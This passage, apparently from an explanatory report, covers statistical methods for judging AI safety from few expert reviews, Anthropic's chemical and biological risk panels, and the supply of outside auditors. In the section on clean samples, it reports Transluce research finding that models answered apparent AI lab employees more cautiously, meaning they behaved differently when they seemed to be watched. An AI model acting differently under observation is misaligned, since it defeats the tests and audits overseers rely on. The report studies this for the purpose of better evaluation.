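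None of these experiments shows that assistance saves time, but debate could replace expert hours with cheaper non-expert hours. Each of Carro and colleagues' debates contained at most 600 words, which take about three minutes to read. Individual judgements made after reading a debate were right 61 percent of the time across two pooled experiments. At that accuracy, about 20 judgements are worth one error-free label, so a non-expert would need to read for about an hour to produce the equivalent of one such label. Keeping only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were right 75 percent of the time, would reduce the number of debates needed from about 20 to about 15.

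This calculation assumes that errors are unrelated, which would be false if the debaters' arguments misled most readers in the same way.

Before relying on assistance, a developer should compare assisted evaluators with unaided ones and with the AI system's verdict alone, on cases with known answers. The test needs plenty of cases that the AI system gets wrong. If the system is right 75 percent of the time, 100 random cases will include about 25 errors, and an evaluator's accuracy on those 25 would have a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

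## Safety judgements from a small number of expert reviews

Judging safety means deciding whether an output crosses an absolute threshold, such as giving real help to someone building a weapon. Preferences, and the Bradley–Terry rewards fitted to them, only compare answers, so they can't supply that threshold. Harmful outputs are also usually rare, and missing one tends to do far more damage than a false alarm.

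If releasing a harmful output is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking is better on average whenever the probability of harm is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. A reviewer who blocks only outputs that are more likely harmful than not uses a threshold of 50 percent.

This also changes how a developer should combine votes. Suppose three reviewers judge 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are harmful. The reviewers err independently, and each catches 60 percent of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. A majority vote catches 32 of the 50 and raises almost no false alarms. Acting on any single flag catches 47 but raises about 28 false alarms, which is a good trade if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The choice of reviewers also matters, because majority verdicts on harm can change when a developer removes the less consistent raters.

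### What a clean sample can show

If a share p of outputs is harmful, the chance that n random reviews contain no harmful output is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Random reviews, no harm found | Highest compatible rate | Harmful outputs among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 3,000 |
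| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | about 750 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |

A developer who spends all 400 specialist hours on one-hour reviews of randomly chosen outputs and finds nothing still can't rule out 750 harmful outputs, though the true number may be zero. If there were 100 harmful outputs, the reviews would miss all of them two times in three. Finding a single harmful output in 300 reviews raises the upper bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

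The bound also applies only to outputs like the ones in the sample. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes research by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered AI lab employees more cautiously. Finding no harmful outputs in a developer's own tests may therefore be weak evidence about ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need samples from times when the model doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reviewing random interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, because random samples measure how often known kinds of harm occur now, and a developer needs other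 methods to look for kinds that have not appeared yet.

### Correcting for missed harms

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful output they read. Let s be the share of harmful outputs they catch, a the share of harmless outputs they wrongly flag, and π the true rate of harm. The share they flag is

f = s · π + a · (1 − π)

which rearranges to

π = (f − a) / (s − a)

If reviewers catch 60 percent of harmful outputs, raise false alarms on 1 percent of harmless ones and flag 4 percent of all outputs, the true rate of harmful outputs is (0.04 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 5.1 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

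The correction also increases the standard error. With 400 reviews and a 4 percent flag rate, dividing by 0.59 raises it from 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points. Missed harms also make a sample with no flags weaker evidence of safety. If reviewers miss 40 percent of harms, 300 reviews with no flags rule out only harm rates above about 1.7 percent.

A developer can estimate the false alarm rate by examining flagged outputs more closely. The catch rate is harder to estimate because the missed harms are among the outputs nobody flagged. Comparing two reviewers doesn't reveal the harms that both miss. The developer therefore has to plant harmful outputs among the others, or use real ones known from earlier incidents, and count how many the reviewers catch.

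Small tests of this kind give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted cases, their true catch rate is probably between 39 and 78 percent. The estimated rate of harm is then between 3.9 and 8.0 percent, before accounting for sampling error in the flag rate. Natural harms may also be harder to spot than planted ones. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the planted harms but only 30 percent of the natural ones, the 4 percent flag rate means that about 10 percent of outputs are harmful, twice the corrected estimate.

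### Prediction-powered inference

An AI judge can read all 100,000 outputs, but its verdicts contain errors of unknown size. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert reviews to correct the judge's overall rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published the method in *Science* in 2023, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites it in work on AI judges. The estimate is

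judge's rate on all outputs + (experts' rate − judge's rate) on the reviewed outputs

Suppose the judge flags 8 percent of all outputs. In a random sample of 400, it also flags 8 percent, while experts flag 6 percent. The estimate is 8 + (6 − 8) = 6 percent, the same as the experts' figure. If the judge had flagged 10 percent of the sample and the experts still 6 percent, the sample would probably have contained more suspicious outputs than usual. The estimate corrects for this and would have been 8 + (6 − 10) = 4 percent.

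This makes the estimate more precise only if the judge rarely disagrees with the experts about individual outputs. The experts' rate alone has a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94/400), or 1.2 percentage points. With the judge, the sampling error comes from the differences between the two verdicts. If they differ on a share d of outputs, the standard error is √((d − 0.02²)/400), where 0.02 is the gap between the two rates. This is 1.0 point when d is 4 percent. When d is 10 percent, it rises to 1.6 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

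A tuned version from 2024, called PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

experts' rate on the sample + λ · (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is the covariance of the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. This λ is 0.61 at 4 percent disagreement and 0.21 at 10 percent.

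| Method | Standard error (points) | Expert reviews needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 1.19 | 400 |
| 4% disagreement, untuned | 0.99 | 570 |
| 4% disagreement, tuned | 0.85 | 790 |
| 10% disagreement, untuned | 1.58 | 230 |
| 10% disagreement, tuned | 1.15 | 420 |

In this example, a good judge at best roughly doubles the value of the 400 reviews. The judge must be much more accurate when harms are rare. The untuned method improves on the expert reviews alone only if the judge's rate of disagreement with experts is below about the rate of harm, here 5.7 percent. If only 1 percent of outputs are harmful, a judge that disagrees with experts 3 percent of the time makes the untuned estimate worse. The 400 reviews would also then include only about four harmful outputs, too few to estimate λ well or to trust the usual standard errors.

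The 400 outputs have to be a random sample, and the judge must not have learned from the experts' verdicts on them. Even then, the method estimates the share of outputs the experts would have flagged if they had read everything, rather than the share that are actually harmful. If the experts catch 60 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones, the 6 percent estimate still needs the earlier correction, which raises it to about 8.5 percent.

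### Reviewing suspicious cases first

Experts who review a random sample spend most of their time on harmless outputs. In the example with 4 percent disagreement, the experts would find harm in 5,000 of the 8,000 outputs that the judge flags and in 1,000 of the 92,000 that it doesn't. In a random sample of 400 outputs, they would find only about 24 harmful ones. If they instead review 200 flagged and 200 unflagged outputs, they should find about 127 harmful outputs, nearly all of them flagged.

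The raw rate in this sample, 127 out of 400, is 32 percent, more than five times the true rate. To correct it, the developer weights each review by the number of outputs it represents. A flagged review represents 8,000/200 = 40 outputs and an unflagged one 92,000/200 = 460. If the experts find harm in 125 flagged and 2 unflagged outputs, the estimated total is

125 × 40 + 2 × 460 = 5,920

or 5.9 percent. The standard error is about 0.7 points, against 1.2 for a random sample of the same size. Stratified versions of prediction-powered inference, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) cites, also divide outputs into groups and correct the judge separately in each.

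The best split between flagged and unflagged outputs depends on the purpose. A developer who wants harmful examples to fix should review mostly flagged outputs. For estimating the overall rate of harm, the most precise split in this example is reviewing about 115 flagged outputs and 285 unflagged ones, because the unflagged group is so large that a small error in its estimated rate matters. If experts review 200 unflagged outputs, each harmful one they find adds 460 to the estimated total. If they find none, the group could still contain nearly 1,400 harmful outputs.

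All of this requires the developer to know each output's probability of being sampled. If experts choose which outputs to review based on suspicion, the harms they find give a minimum count but no estimate of the rate.

### Expert reviews in Anthropic's system cards

Developers also use small expert panels to judge what a model could help someone do, and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading expertise needed to develop new ones.

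Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. One reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had counted against CB-2. The expert reviews of Mythos 5.1 therefore matter for both decisions.

For those reviews, specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios. Anthropic asked them to rate each scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3 and the model's "uplift", meaning how much it helped, from 0 to 4. An uplift of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means using it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

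The biologists' median uplift score was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Anthropic reported the chemists' ratings separately, which is better than publishing only an average, but described no step for resolving the disagreement. Its cause is unclear. The third chemist may have applied a stricter standard, or may have been less able to get useful answers from the model. The second explanation is plausible because Anthropic's science fellows found they needed subject expertise to frame useful questions. If each chemist had also rated the other two's conversations with the model, the scores would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

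Anthropic put more emphasis on the highest score, noting that no expert had yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert. This suits a safety judgement because a model that greatly helps one specialist in ten could be dangerous even if the median score is low. But a small panel, like any small sample, can miss such specialists. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three on chemical weapons. If nine experts all score below 4, up to 28 percent of comparable experts could still give a 4, at 95 percent confidence. With three experts, the limit is 63 percent. Both figures assume that the panel is a random sample of qualified people, which a recruited panel rarely is.

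A second exercise tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. The plant pathologists' teams scored slightly higher, but one microbiologist's team beat a plant pathologist's team on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

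Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, the company that ran the exercise, concluded that generalists using the model largely overcame the gap in expertise. That may be right, but with only five teams, the exercise could hardly have shown otherwise. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. The graders may also have missed important differences. For example, the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not pointed out.

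Anthropic's decision also rested on the kinds of mistakes the model made. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. These observations support the conclusion better than the scores do, because they show specifically why the model can't yet replace a specialist. The outside review also concludes that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but it criticises the reliance on so few experts and the lack of a disclosed third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk.

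Later exercises were larger, but the threshold remained vague. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, from two scenarios with 16 participants each. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2, but asks what number would have shown that it had, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in capability beforehand. A developer can keep reviewers from gradually getting used to higher scores by deciding in advance which scores would count as crossing the threshold.

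Tests with objective answers can reduce the dependence on expert opinion, though experts still have to supply the material. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The predictions are checked against 21 real results from seven academics, which the model can't have read because they are unpublished. But if each result supplied one yes-or-no question, a score of 70 percent would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Automated tests can also understate what a model can do. The outside review estimates that human participants in one of Anthropic's biology tests had 2 to 10 times the resources that Mythos 5.1 had.

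### The supply of outside auditors

Even careful experts can have a conflict of interest when they work for the developer, so proposals for AI safety increasingly rely on outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the pace of improvement and let outside evaluators work inside them to verify the slowdown. According to Krywko, Amodei said that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes that US federal policy require independent tests of biological capabilities.

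These proposals would add work to a field that is still small and has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Krywko also reports that it is hard to find enough qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. Adding more people with the same background therefore doesn't fill the gaps. Auditors also need time with the developer's staff, since Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none.

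Current arrangements are more modest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, among the model's external testers. METR (2026) was unpaid and had access to the model over 10 business days. It used five tasks to study whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research, and did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

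Ten business days is also short for measuring rare harms. At one hour per output, four full-time reviewers could check about 300 outputs in that time. If they caught every harmful output and found none, that would be enough to rule out a rate above 1 percent. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent in the same time would take about 38 reviewers.

Putting auditors inside a company would give them more time and better access, but could make them less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this invites "cultural capture", and Chiodo warned that auditors who befriend the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Both also object to Amodei's plan to let Anthropic redact sensitive material, although he said it could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. For biological risks, SecureBio reports that access varies between developers,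 that companies often decide what outsiders may test, and that nothing requires developers to act on outsiders' findings.
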